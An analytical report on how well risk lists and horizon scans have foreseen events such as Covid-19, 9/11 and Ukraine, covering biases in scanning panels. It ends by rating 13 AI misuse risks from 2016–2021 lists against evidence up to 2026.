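For the 2020 edition of its annual risk survey, the World Economic Forum asked people in its network to rate a set of global risks from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. Infectious disease ranked tenth for impact, just behind human-made environmental disasters, and did not make the top ten for likelihood over the next decade. International Environment Forum's *WEF Global Risks Report 2020* reproduces both lists. The report came out on 15 January 2020 and did not mention Covid-19, as Knutson (2020) points out in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*.

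Infectious disease had once ranked much higher. It was first for impact in 2006 and again in 2021, according to Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021). In 2015, after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, it was second, according to *World Economic Forum Pandemic Is One Risk Among Many*, an article from GARP, an association of risk managers. The same article says infectious disease missed the top ten in 2020, which is true of the likelihood list but not of the impact list.

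The Forum's respondents were not clearly wrong to leave infectious disease out of the likelihood list, even though a pandemic began almost at once. British officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, or about 26% over ten years, and a risk with those odds can reasonably rank below extreme weather, which is certain to strike somewhere. Ranking infectious disease tenth for impact is harder to defend. The same officials thought a bad influenza pandemic could kill 750,000 people in the UK alone, yet the respondents ranked cyberattacks and water crises higher.

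The Forum's own writers were more worried than its respondents. *Going Viral* (2019), a chapter of the Forum's 2019 report, argued that changes in how people live had raised the risk of a devastating natural outbreak. *False Positive* (2020), a chapter of the 2020 report, warned that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic or pandemic, and mentioned SARS and MERS, two coronavirus diseases. After the pandemic began, *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021) listed both editions among the Forum's earlier health warnings.

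That is accurate, but a critic could just as accurately cite the 2020 rankings. Before searching a report, a reviewer should decide which part of it counts. If readers use the report to set priorities, the ranking is the natural choice. The World Economic Forum's president, Børge Brende, has conceded that infectious disease fell in the rankings while the real risk of a pandemic was rising, according to StrategicRisk's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk*.

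### Pandemic influenza in the British risk assessments

The UK government produced two classified risk assessments, one looking five years ahead and the other 20, until it merged them in 2019. From 2005 until just before Covid-19, officials consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk facing the country, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024). A simple count would score this as a hit, but Baroness Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, concluded in her *Chair's statement* (2024) that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

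The assessments had only two scenarios for human infectious disease. Each was a "reasonable worst case" that stood for a whole group of risks.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The UK's 2019 National Security Risk Assessment included a pandemic influenza scenario with 820,000 deaths and an emerging infectious disease scenario with 200. Covid-19 killed well over 200,000 people in the UK, a death toll between those two estimates.

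The low figures came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. In 2013 an expert committee had advised that an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but that nobody could yet say more about its likelihood or impact. The Department of Health still based its scenario on SARS alone. The Inquiry calls this a significant error, because it gave planners the impression that a new disease other than influenza would not spread widely enough to cause a pandemic.

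The two scenarios also rested on opposite assumptions about the response. The influenza scenario included no countermeasures, so planners assumed mass illness and prepared to cope with it. In the 2019 scenario for a new disease, basic contact tracing brought the outbreak under control. Nobody had written a scenario for a very large outbreak that testing, tracing and quarantine might slow. An official whose job included pandemic preparedness told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her.

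The Inquiry also found that the assessments mostly treated emergencies one at a time and ignored the harm that a response might do. (Lockdown contributed to the 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.) They also neglected the poor health and poverty that made many people vulnerable, and they had little connection with actual plans. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for this plan, it received only interim plans from two health agencies, and it is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

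Some of this criticism benefits from hindsight, since the Inquiry knew which disease had come. Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the assessments, said it did not realistically have the capacity to prepare several pandemic scenarios. Experts throughout the Western world had also advised that influenza was the greatest threat of this kind. The Inquiry accepts that influenza was and still is, but argues that SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

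Officials were warned about weaknesses in the assessment before the pandemic, so these criticisms don't rely on hindsight. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that the assessment did not consistently drive decisions about prevention, and he raised the matter twice more in 2014. His successor, Patrick Vallance, warned in July 2019 that the method did not capture links between risks well enough. However, these letters criticise the method in general, and in the passages that the Inquiry quotes, neither adviser asks for a pandemic scenario with a different virus.

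Officials could not have written a scenario for every possible virus. Several scientists told the Inquiry that planners should consider every way a disease might spread, which is more practical because there are only a few. The Inquiry would also give likelihood less weight. This makes sense for catastrophes, but a government that gives likelihood very little weight will struggle to keep its list short.

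### Naming, describing, ranking and preparing

A panel can name a risk but describe the wrong version of it, or describe it well and rank it too low. Even when a panel describes a risk well and ranks it high, nobody may prepare for it. The table covers each of these steps, from naming to preparation, for Covid-19.

| Step | World Economic Forum, 2020 report | UK assessment, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the risk | Yes | Yes |
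| Describing the right version | Partly: a chapter mentioned SARS and MERS | No: the only pandemic was influenza |
| Ranking it high | Tenth for impact, outside the top ten for likelihood | Influenza was top; the scenario for other new diseases had 200 deaths |
| Preparing for it | Up to the readers | For the effects of influenza, and inadequately |

In its 2018/2019 risk register, Northern Ireland's health department identified the risk that inadequate planning would leave health and social care unable to respond to an emergency. It took too little action before the pandemic, and the Inquiry heard that it lacked the resources. Across the UK, repeated exercises had exposed shortages of protective equipment, testing, contact tracing and spare hospital capacity, according to Pulse Today's *Overrun health service had no chance of coping with pandemic*.

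It makes sense to judge a panel on the first three steps and its readers on the fourth, because a panel can correct a poor description by adding scenarios but doesn't control whether a ministry buys masks. The British entry could fairly count as a hit for "a pandemic" and a miss for "a pandemic other than influenza", as long as the reviewer reports both.

### The financial crisis, September 11 and Ukraine

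From 1997, the US National Intelligence Council, which does long-term analysis for the intelligence agencies, published a *Global Trends* report every four years, each looking 15 to 20 years ahead. According to The Washington Times (2012), the first, *Global Trends 2010*, gave no warning of the 2008 financial crisis or of the Asian crisis that began the year it was published. The next, *Global Trends 2015*, projected that world growth would return to the high rates of the 1960s and early 1970s. A panel can't reasonably be expected to predict the date of a crash ten years ahead, but this forecast would have discouraged readers from preparing for one.

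The World Economic Forum did better on the financial crisis. In both 2007 and 2008, it ranked a collapse in asset prices as the risk with the greatest impact. This gave little advance notice, because trouble in the American mortgage market was already visible by 2007, and it covered only part of the crisis, which also involved the failure of large banks. Economic risks have since moved up and down the Forum's rankings a good deal. The Forum cites this volatility as a reason not to rule out an economic crisis when such risks rank low, as they did in its 2025 report.

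The National Intelligence Council identified terrorism as a risk but misjudged the form it would take. *Global Trends 2015* appeared less than a year before the September 11 attacks. According to The Washington Times, it predicted that terrorists would continue to attack American military and diplomatic facilities abroad, but did not mention al-Qaeda or an attack on American soil. The report could have helped embassies improve their defences, but it would have been of little use to airlines.

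Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the governments of Germany's eastern neighbours gave warnings. *Foresight Myths, Debunked* (2025), from the German think tank GPPi, compares these warnings to the prophecies of Cassandra because they were ignored. The failure was therefore at least partly a failure to act on warnings. Risk lists are harder to judge on this event. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* notes that, over 20 years, concern about armed conflict between states and about economic confrontation stayed fairly high on average in its rankings. But a high rank for "armed conflict" would have been too general to show a German energy company that it needed another source of gas. A fair test would look for an entry from before 2022 that named Russia and Ukraine, or at least described a large land war in Europe.

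### The dispute over Global Trends

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock argue in *How the intelligence community can better see into the future* (Foreign Policy, 2012) that the reports tend to treat the conventional wisdom of the day as a blueprint for the next 15 to 20 years. In 1997, for instance, the council judged that internal problems would prevent China from becoming the dominant military power in its region by 2010. This was technically correct, but the council did not fully accept the idea of a rising China until 2004, when the rise was already under way.

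They also object to the hedging. *Global Trends 2025* contains the word "could" 220 times, and readers may take it to mean anything from a negligible chance to 50% or more. *Global Trends 2015* has a page of possible shocks outside its main scenarios. One of these, turmoil in Egypt, had happened by the time they wrote, but another, an alliance of China, India and Russia, had not. With enough possibilities on the page, the council can always point to one that happened. But in 1997 it predicted without hedging that North Korea would be transformed within 15 years and that military tension on the peninsula would end.

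Horowitz and Tetlock want the council to attach probabilities to its forecasts and to name early signs that would show whether a scenario was becoming more likely. They cite a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, in which the best combination of methods was about 60% more accurate than a simple average of the forecasters. Both men belonged to one of the competing teams. The tournament is weak evidence about 15-year forecasts because its longest questions ran for about two years. Horowitz and Tetlock acknowledge that 15 years may be too long for any method, but think it would be useful to know that.

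Several people have defended the series. David Gordon, a main author of *Global Trends 2015*, said it was an exploration, not a set of predictions, according to Defense One's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* (2014). Gregory Treverton, who later chaired the council, checked the same report when 2015 arrived. He thought it had done "pretty well" but had relied too much on straight-line projection, as he wrote for the consulting firm SMA. James Joyner of the Atlantic Council argued that governments take so long to buy equipment and train people that they need the best available guess, even if it is often wrong.

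*Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a reply to Horowitz and Tetlock on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, questions whether accuracy is the right measure at all. Leaders who act on a forecast may change the future it described. The reply also doubts that policymakers use such reports much, and warns that better scores could give them unfounded confidence. These are good reasons to evaluate how people use a report as well as how accurate it is. But they do little to excuse the North Korea forecast, since nobody suggests that American policy prevented it from coming true.

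The National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic study of its first four *Global Trends* reports. According to the council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, the reviewers found that the reports had the direction of change right ("China up, Russia down") but tended to underestimate its speed. The reviewers also asked for more discussion of crises and sudden breaks.

In the Washington Examiner article *The World of 2030*, defence analyst David Adesnik disputes even the claim that the council got the direction of trends right. In 1997 the council expected the authority of Russia's central government to keep eroding. In 2008 it foresaw energy scarcity, and in 2012 it foresaw American energy independence without acknowledging the reversal. Mathew Burrows, the principal author of the 2012 report, has said that the council's worries about Europe in 2004 came true after 2008. Adesnik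 agrees that the 2004 report raised the problems of an ageing workforce and expensive welfare programmes. But its main finding was that an enlarged Europe could gain influence in the world, and it raised the possibility that Europe might become a superpower. Burrows and Adesnik could judge the same report differently by citing different claims, so a reviewer has to score all of a report's main claims.

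In August 2025 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced that it was closing the group that wrote the Global Trends series, so there may be no more editions to score. ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and said that others in the intelligence agencies had used it to push a partisan agenda. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials suggested another motive, which was that the series' material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

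### Scans that nobody evaluated or used

Most government scans have had much less scrutiny than *Global Trends*. *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation using a weight of evidence* (Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues, 2016) summarises reviews of scanning in British government agencies and in a network of Australasian ones. The scans fitted poorly with how departments made decisions and set priorities, and officials struggled to keep an open mind about uncertain information. Nobody had meaningfully evaluated the results or shown how decision-makers could use them. The accuracy of these scans is therefore unknown, and the few programmes with a published record may not be typical.

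Habegger (2009), in *Horizon Scanning in Government*, reviewed programmes in the UK, Singapore and the Netherlands for the Swiss government. He concluded that new insights do not turn into policy without strong backing from senior policymakers, and that everyone involved soon loses interest if the results have no effect on decisions. This is plausible, but he did not test the programmes. He worked mainly from published literature and official documents, and officials from the three countries checked his accounts.

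Making forecasts more accurate would not necessarily get them used. Prediction markets and polls often produce more accurate forecasts than traditional intelligence analysis, yet American agencies have not systematically adopted them. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed national security professionals to find out why in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022).

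Between 2011 and 2014, Garnett and colleagues tried to make their scans for a partnership of British government bodies more useful. They assessed how plausible and important each issue was and what it implied for policy, and recorded the type and date of every source. When experts judged an issue implausible, the team kept it in a database for later scans. If other offices did the same, a reviewer could look up whether scanners had rejected a missed issue or never come across it.

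## Biases that show up in scans, and how to detect them

A bias is an error that pushes a scan's results in the same direction each time, so repeating the scan with the same kind of experts won't remove it. Organisers have long suspected several biases and have changed their procedures to counter them, but they have seldom measured either the biases or the effects of the changes. The table separates what people have measured in horizon scans from what they only suspect.

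| Bias | Measured | Only suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Panel composition | Who took part | Other people would have chosen a different list |
| Expertise | Little relation between experts' fields and topics, in one series | Experts score their own fields differently |
| Broad wording | No figures | Broad issues score higher |
| Scoring fatigue | No figures | An issue's place in the list affects its score |
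| Novelty rule | How many participants already knew each issue | How much serious risk the rule removes |
| Group discussion | Rankings change a great deal | Group pressure causes some of the change |
| Hindsight | No figures | Reviewers read old texts too generously or too harshly |
| Panels marking their own work | How many reviewers had been on the panel | They score leniently |
| Selective publication | Several look-backs cover only chosen issues | Unsuccessful scans go unreviewed |

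### Who is on the panel

Participants propose issues that they or their contacts have come across. A panel of academics may not hear of a company's plans until the company announces them, however carefully the panel scores the issues it does know about.

Two bioengineering scans give unusually full details of their panels. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, had 27 participants, all based in the UK or the US. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, recruited 38 people from six continents, but they acknowledge that most came from developed economies and that industry, policymakers and communities were underrepresented.

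Thirteen of the 38 panel members could not attend the workshop, which left nobody from Peru, Zambia or Malaysia. The workshop scores decided the final list, so organisers should report who was present for the last vote as well as whom they recruited.

The 2017 and 2020 lists differ substantially, but we can't tell from them how much of the difference was due to the panel. Half of the 2020 participants were new, more of them were social scientists, and they gave more weight to climate change and to who funds research. But the organisers had also widened the definition of bioengineering, which let in two of the 20 issues. There was also new science to consider. All the research behind one issue, electronic probes that mimic neurons, dated from the three years between the scans.

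Some evidence also suggests that different panels choose similar subjects. *Priority Questions and Horizon Scanning for Conservation* compares projects in several regions and reports strong correlations between panels in the share of topics given to each category. This is only partly reassuring, because two panels could each devote a fifth of their lists to pollution and name entirely different pollutants, or both could overlook the same one.

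Organisers can check which issues depend on one group by recalculating the final ranking without each group in turn, such as academics or government scientists. Recalculating cannot reveal an issue that nobody proposed, so they also need suggestions from outside the panel or an automated search. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* notes that automated searches are more systematic but depend on the choice of keywords, while experts may know of things that are not yet online.

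Recruiting more widely is the obvious remedy, but people with the missing knowledge can be hard to find or keep. After ten years of conservation scans, Sutherland and Ockendon were still struggling to find people who understood the range of new technologies well. One person from the agrochemical industry agreed to take part in *A horizon scan of future threats and opportunities for pollinators and pollination* but withdrew before the end of the first stage. Industry did take part in *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, though one of the 18 experts later left the author list because of a conflict of interest. Organisers could let people with a commercial stake propose issues and answer questions without giving them a vote. None of these scans shows whether a more varied panel is more accurate.

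### Whether experts favour their own fields

Marine biologists may propose more marine issues than other people do, and may consider them more important. If so, a panel's list would partly reflect who is on it.

In their 2019 review of the conservation series, Sutherland and colleagues compared participants' expertise with the topics the panels had identified over ten years and found "little evidence" of a relationship. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the only direct test of this bias in the series.

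However, the test could easily have missed a real effect. *A horizon scan of emerging issues for global conservation in 2019*, by Sutherland, Broad and colleagues, sorts the 150 topics from those ten years into 11 categories. The largest, energy and resource use, has 30 topics, while marine conservation has 11. If the panel had twice as many marine specialists in five of the ten years, and this doubled the expected number of marine topics in those years, a standard one-sided test on 11 topics would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time. Pooling the categories would help, but the panels may also have been too similar from year to year to compare. Just over 70 experts filled all the places in ten scans of about 20 to 28 people each, so the average expert took part about three times.

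The test also applies only to fields that the panels covered. If no panel had an expert on shipping finance, for example, the test would not show the lack of topics from that field as a bias.

The effect might really be small because of how the scans are run. Participants ask other people for ideas (about 495 people for the 2019 list), and the organisers assign each issue to people who did not submit it. In the 2020 bioengineering scan, at least two participants acting as "cynics" researched each issue before the workshop, and the person who had proposed it could not speak until at least three others had. This stops an enthusiastic proposer from framing the discussion, but Kemp and colleagues did not compare this format with an ordinary discussion.

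A more sensitive test would use scores instead of published topics. For each issue, a reviewer would compare the scores from specialists in that field with everyone else's. If specialists regularly score their own field higher than others do, the panel is biased, even if the final list looks balanced. Kemp and colleagues published their anonymised score sheets, and future organisers could make this test possible by including each scorer's field in theirs.

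### Broad and narrow wording

Wintle and colleagues warn that a very broad issue, such as "regulation of bioengineering", typically scores higher than a highly specific one. A broad issue contains many narrower ones, so a participant who is worried about any of them has a reason to score it highly. It is also more likely to come true in some form, so broad wording can help it again when a reviewer checks it ten years later.

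This is the organisers' experience rather than a measured result. They could easily test it by writing a broad and a narrow version of each of ten issues and giving each version to a random half of the panel. For a past scan, outsiders could rate the breadth of every issue on the long list and check whether the broader ones scored higher.

To get issues of similar breadth, Wintle and colleagues sent participants one example at five levels of detail. The subject was dual-use research, meaning research that people could use to do good or harm:

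- Level 1, too broad: dual-use research in general.
- Level 3, about right: changing regulation of experiments that give an organism new functions, with the American moratorium on such research as an illustration.
- Level 5, too narrow: a single symposium about the moratorium.

They asked for issues at roughly level 3. In 2020, Kemp and colleagues similarly asked participants to focus on one area within a general topic. Neither team reports how much these instructions changed the scores.

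Sutherland and Ockendon also prefer specific issues. In their experience the most successful ones are often specific, such as lionfish invading the Atlantic, because people find vague ones difficult to respond to. But a strict rule against broad issues can exclude dangers that arise from several technologies together and may not fit into any one issue. The 2020 bioengineering panel discussed seven general themes, including inequality, the misuse of technology and the way different technologies combine, but judged none of them precise enough for the list. Kemp and colleagues described the themes separately in their article, which is a sensible compromise.

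### Scoring fatigue

Participants may score the eightieth issue on a list less carefully, or less generously, than the eighth. If everyone gets the list in the same order, this affects the same issues each time.

Sutherland and colleagues varied the order of issues between participants for the 2019 conservation scan, and again for 2026, out of concern that fatigue might affect scores. The 2019 article supports this concern only with a 2011 study of judges' decisions. Judges hear one case after another in court, whereas scan participants can take breaks and may have weeks to fill in a score sheet (about three weeks in the 2020 bioengineering scan). A fatigue effect is plausible in horizon scans, but its size is unknown.

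Varying the order spreads the effect of tiredness over more issues, so that it adds random error instead of consistently disadvantaging the same ones. It doesn't reduce the tiredness itself. With only three orders, as in 2026, some issues can still appear late in two of them by chance.

Random orders make the bias easy to measure. An analyst can compare each issue's scores when it appeared early with its scores when it appeared late, then average the difference across issues. The organisers of the 2026 scan should already have the data for this. They could drop the precaution if the average difference is close to zero, or give each participant only part of the list if it is large.

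The workshop may be a bigger source of bias. In 2019 the bioengineering panel discussed 41 issues for about ten minutes each, almost seven hours in all, and voted on each straight afterwards. Everyone heard the issues in the same order, so separate lists could not protect the issues that came late. Organisers could split the panel into two rooms with opposite orders, or let everyone revise their scores the next morning. They could at least publish the order of discussion, so that others can check whether the early issues scored better.

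### The novelty rule

Exploratory scans leave out well-known dangers on purpose, so an issue's absence from the list does not mean that the risk is low.

According to the 2019 conservation article, the panel dropped portable DNA tests for detecting illegal wildlife trade because they were too well known. It found too little evidence to include protectionist trade policies or "daisy-chain" gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population but eventually stop. A reader who sees only the 15 published issues can't tell which of these reasons kept another issue off the list.

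Panels can also disagree about what is too uncertain to include. The conservation panel left out daisy drives, but less than two years earlier the 2017 bioengineering panel had included them in an issue it expected to be relevant within five years. The panels were asking different questions, since the conservationists cared about effects on wildlife, but a reader could easily take the later omission as reassurance.

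Panels vary a lot in how strictly they apply the novelty rule. In the 2020 bioengineering scan, participants had on average heard of 69% of the issues on the final list, barely less than the 71% for the shortlist. At least ten of the 20 final issues would have exceeded the 55% limit that the conservation panel used for 2026. Asking experts for novel issues is therefore not enough to get them. The bioengineering list may still be useful, because its participants were specialists scanning their own field, and an issue that most of them know may be new to a government.

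A familiar category of risk can also mislead, because it may include a version that nobody has prepared for. The British government, for example, had planned for influenza but faced a coronavirus. The conservation panel allows for this by accepting a well-known issue if its intensity or effects have changed markedly.

The scoring method makes the effect of the novelty rule hard to detect afterwards. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, a score of 1 could mean that an issue was well known, or that it was obscure and unlikely to matter, so a serious but familiar issue could receive the same score as a trivial one. Kemp and colleagues considered asking for separate scores for plausibility, novelty and impact, but decided against it because they expected it to burden participants for little benefit and wanted to keep their results comparable with those of 2017.

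Separate scores for impact and novelty would make the scan much more useful to anyone judging risk. With little extra work, the organisers could then publish a second list of issues that scored high on impact and low on novelty. Readers would no longer have to guess whether the panel had dismissed a danger or found it too familiar.

### What discussion does to the scores

Discussion can improve scores by spreading information, or distort them by pressuring people to agree. The bioengineering scans used a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a recent variant of the Delphi method. Participants research the issues and score them in private, discuss them, then score them again in private. The organisers combine the second scores mathematically rather than asking the group to reach a consensus. eLife's *Talking Points* interview with Bonnie Wintle, who led the 2017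 scan, also mentions anonymity and ground rules for discussion as ways to limit individual and group biases.

The 2020 ranking changed a lot after discussion. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation changed people's views.

If the panel had drawn its final 20 at random from the 41 shortlisted issues, about ten would have come from outside the original top 20. The actual number was 11, so whether a shortlisted issue made the final list was almost unrelated to whether it had ranked in the top 20 in the first round.

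Useful new information could explain this, but so could other things. A third of the people who scored the issues in the first round were not at the workshop. Individual scores may also be so unstable that people would have changed them without any discussion. And some participants may have followed the most persuasive speaker, even though they voted in private.

Organisers could tell these explanations apart with little extra work. They could recalculate the first-round ranking using only the people who attended the workshop, which would remove the effect of absences. They could ask participants to rescore a few issues before discussing them, to see how much scores change without discussion. They could also have two separate groups discuss the same issues. If both groups moved an issue in the same direction, shared information would be a likely reason, but if they moved it in opposite directions,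 the result probably depended on who spoke.

Studies of forecasting offer some support for the method. Kemp and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hanea and colleagues as evidence that sharing information makes Delphi-style forecasts more accurate. This is relevant to the comparison with simple averaging, because IDEA also averages people's judgements, but only after research, discussion and a chance to revise.

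The comparison with prediction markets is less certain. In one passage, Kemp and colleagues write that structured methods such as Delphi and IDEA outperform prediction markets. In another, citing the same 2017 study, they write only that IDEA "performed well relative to prediction markets in early studies". The more cautious claim is safer, especially because Wintle co-wrote both Hanea studies and took part in both bioengineering scans. Kemp and colleagues give no figures for any advantage, and they add that Delphi is difficult to evaluate because it is used inconsistently.

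Even a clear advantage in forecasting might not carry over to horizon scanning, because a forecast has a correct answer that researchers can check, whereas a scan's participants score how suitable an issue is for a list. Agreement after discussion isn't evidence of accuracy either, as the record of Japan's national surveys shows.

Kemp and colleagues also tried using "devil's advocates", whose role they kept secret from the rest of the group. Two people proposed more speculative issues at the start, and two others argued against the dominant view at the workshop. They did this to help the panel consider unlikely events with large effects, which most forecasting methods handle badly.

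Four of the nine issues from the devil's advocates reached the final list (44%), compared with 16 of the other 74 (22%). Kemp and colleagues call the advocates disproportionately successful. They may have been, but nine issues chosen at random from the original 83 would have done at least as well about 14% of the time. The advocates' issues were also only slightly less familiar than average. On average, 68% of participants had heard of them. Without the two best-known issues the figure falls to 61%, but dropping the most familiar issues from any set would lower its average. The experiment needs few resources and is worth repeating, because combined results from several scans could show whether using devil's advocates works.

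Organisers must also choose how to combine the scores. The conservation series now uses the median instead of the mean, a change that Sutherland and Ockendon say is meant to reduce bias. The median prevents a few people from pushing an issue up the list with extreme scores, but it also reduces the influence of a well-informed minority. If 10 of 26 participants ranked an issue first and the rest ranked it twentieth, its mean rank would be about 13 and its median rank would be 20.

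The bioengineering scans average standardised scores instead:

z = (score − participant's mean score) ÷ standard deviation of the participant's scores

This corrects for generous and strict scorers while preserving the gaps between each person's scores, so strong support from a minority still counts. Neither method is right for every purpose, so organisers can use both and look at any issue that makes the list under only one. If its supporters are mostly specialists in the subject, the panel should probably discuss it again.

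### Biases in the evaluations

People who check old scans can be biased too. Once they know what happened, they may read a vague sentence as a clear prediction, or think an event that surprised everyone was easy to foresee. None of the evaluations described so far measured this hindsight effect. A reviewer could test for it by giving the same old text to two groups, telling only one of them the outcome, and asking both to write down what the panel had predicted. If the informed group found a more specific prediction, hindsight would be the likely reason.

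Panels also tend to score their own scans, as the first conservation panel largely did. This may have made the scores more generous, but measuring the effect would require outsiders to score the same 15 issues by the same rules.

The clearest sign of bias is selective reporting. The conservation panel's yearly look-backs cover only some of the issues on each old list. Kemp and colleagues likewise describe developments in only four of the 20 issues from the 2017 bioengineering scan: human embryo editing, military funding, enhanced photosynthesis and platform technologies for responding to pandemics. All four had advanced or remained important. Kemp and colleagues do not assess how the other 16 turned out, so the success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

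One of the four also looks less successful when judged on timing. The 2017 panel expected platform technologies to become most relevant after more than ten years. Less than three years after the list appeared, researchers were using such platforms to develop vaccines against Covid-19. The panel chose the right subject, but a health ministry that trusted its timeline would have started preparing too late. Experts have made similar errors about the speed of AI progress.

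Success stories can also become stronger as people retell them. Kemp and colleagues credit the conservation scans with identifying gene editing for invasive species about six years before it captured public attention. But the conservation panel itself later reported that such methods had seldom been used in the field. Both accounts can be true, because a method can attract attention without being used much, but a reader who saw only the first would probably overestimate what had happened.

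Sutherland and colleagues are franker about one of the examples in their 2019 conservation article. Among the developments that support their approach, they cite the European Parliament's January 2018 vote to ban electric pulse trawling, a fishing method that the panel had listed for 2016. But they also note that the fishing was continuing much as before, and that the quick political response may mean researchers and policymakers already knew about the problem.

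It is harder to find out whether organisers leave unsuccessful scans unevaluated, because there is no record of the missing evaluations. One way to check is to list every scan at least ten years old in a field and evaluate a random sample. If these do worse than the scans with published evaluations, the existing record is too favourable. Until somebody does this, it is reasonable to treat published success rates as more likely to be too high than too low.

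## AI risk lists checked against events up to 2026

Nobody appears to have published an item-by-item check of an AI risk scan against later events, so the ratings below are this report's own. They cover 13 items from lists published between 2016 and 2021. Five of the 13 were widespread by 2026, and another five had partly come true. The lists gave good warning of what criminals, hackers and governments would do with AI, but much less warning of harms that nobody intends, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

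### The nearest thing to a published evaluation

AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University, comes closest. Every five years it recruits a panel of researchers to answer the same questions. Its organisers also asked the 2021 panel what had changed since the first report in 2016.

The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), its panel compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. The panel concluded that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be in 2026. It names the creative industries, mathematics and software development as fields that people had thought were beyond AI's reach. A one-line summary in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes a technology that "has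 outrun both expectations and governance".

This judgment is about the pace of the whole field. How accurately a panel predicted that pace doesn't show whether it identified the right dangers. In its 12 published takeaways, the 2026 panel does not mark the earlier panel's statements right or wrong, so the takeaways give no success rate.

CSER's *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019), by a co-author of a 2018 report on the misuse of AI, also returned to that report's subject. But it appeared only 19 months after the report, which looked five years ahead, so it was too early for a fair test.

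### The lists

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes deliberate attacks that AI already made possible or might plausibly make possible within five years. Its 26 authors drew on a February 2017 workshop at Oxford and on later research. The workshop included experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism.

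*AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) collected possible criminal uses of AI and sorted them into types. Experts from universities, companies, the police, government and state security agencies then ranked 20 crimes in order of concern (Greatrix, *AI enabled future crime*).

The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, produced the *AI Barometer Report* (2020) from workshops and scoring exercises. More than 120 panellists assessed opportunities and risks in five sectors, according to AI Standards Hub's *AI barometer 2020* (2022). A 2021 edition added recruitment and workforce management, education, and transport and logistics.

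The AI100 panels had the broadest task. The 2016 panel looked at how AI might affect life in a typical North American city by 2030. The 2021 panel of 17 experts answered 14 questions, including one about AI's most pressing dangers.

These lists have different deadlines. The 2018 report's five-year period ended in February 2023, although *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the report, refers to the coming decade. The crime ranking covers the 15 years to 2035, and the first AI100 report covers the period to 2030. Items on the last two lists that have not happened yet may still happen before their deadlines.

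### Thirteen items marked

*The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* offers a useful starting point for a marking rule. It treats a future crime as having arrived when a new method of committing crime emerges on a significant scale and existing police or legal systems can register it. The rule here extends this to harms that are not crimes:

- "Widespread" means that people have repeatedly used AI in the way described, or that many people have felt the effect.
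- "Partial" means a few real cases, strong results in experiments only, or an outcome that matches part of the entry.
- "Not seen" applies only to events so conspicuous that they could hardly have gone unnoticed.
- "Cannot be judged" covers things that may have happened in secret or that nobody has looked for systematically.

The evidence for each mark dates from 2025 or 2026. Older cases count only towards timing.

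| Item | Listed in | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices in fraud | 2018, 2020 | Widespread | February 2025: callers using an Italian minister's cloned voice obtained almost €1 million |
| Tailored phishing and other social engineering | 2018, 2020 | Widespread | 2025: romance scams with deepfakes, AI-assisted phishing sites |
| Automated discovery of software flaws | 2018 | Widespread | November 2026: over 100,000 flaws recorded in the year so far, more than twice the 2025 total |
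| Automated hacking | 2018, 2020 | Partial | September 2025: AI did most of the work in an attack on about 30 organisations |
| Global ransomware outbreak using AI-found flaws | 2018 | Not seen | November 2026: AI experts still describe severe harm of this kind as a possibility |
| Poisoned training data | 2018, 2020 | Cannot be judged | October 2025: the method worked in experiments |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | 2018, 2020 | Cannot be judged | January 2025: two prominent vehicle attacks had human drivers |
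| Mass attacks with autonomous drones | 2018, 2020 | Partial | June 2025: Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 drones, which had human pilots |
| Fabricated videos of politicians | 2018, 2020 | Widespread | October 2025: a fake news bulletin during Ireland's presidential election |
| Personalised political persuasion | 2018 | Partial | June 2026: AI persuaded people better than debate champions did |
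| Automated surveillance of dissent | 2018 | Widespread | March 2025: UN investigators described its use in Iran |
| Biased algorithms | UK Barometer, 2020 | Partial | December 2025: British police software made more false matches for some ethnic groups |
| Workers displaced by AI | AI100, 2016 | Partial | 2026: employment of young software developers down nearly 20% since 2024 |

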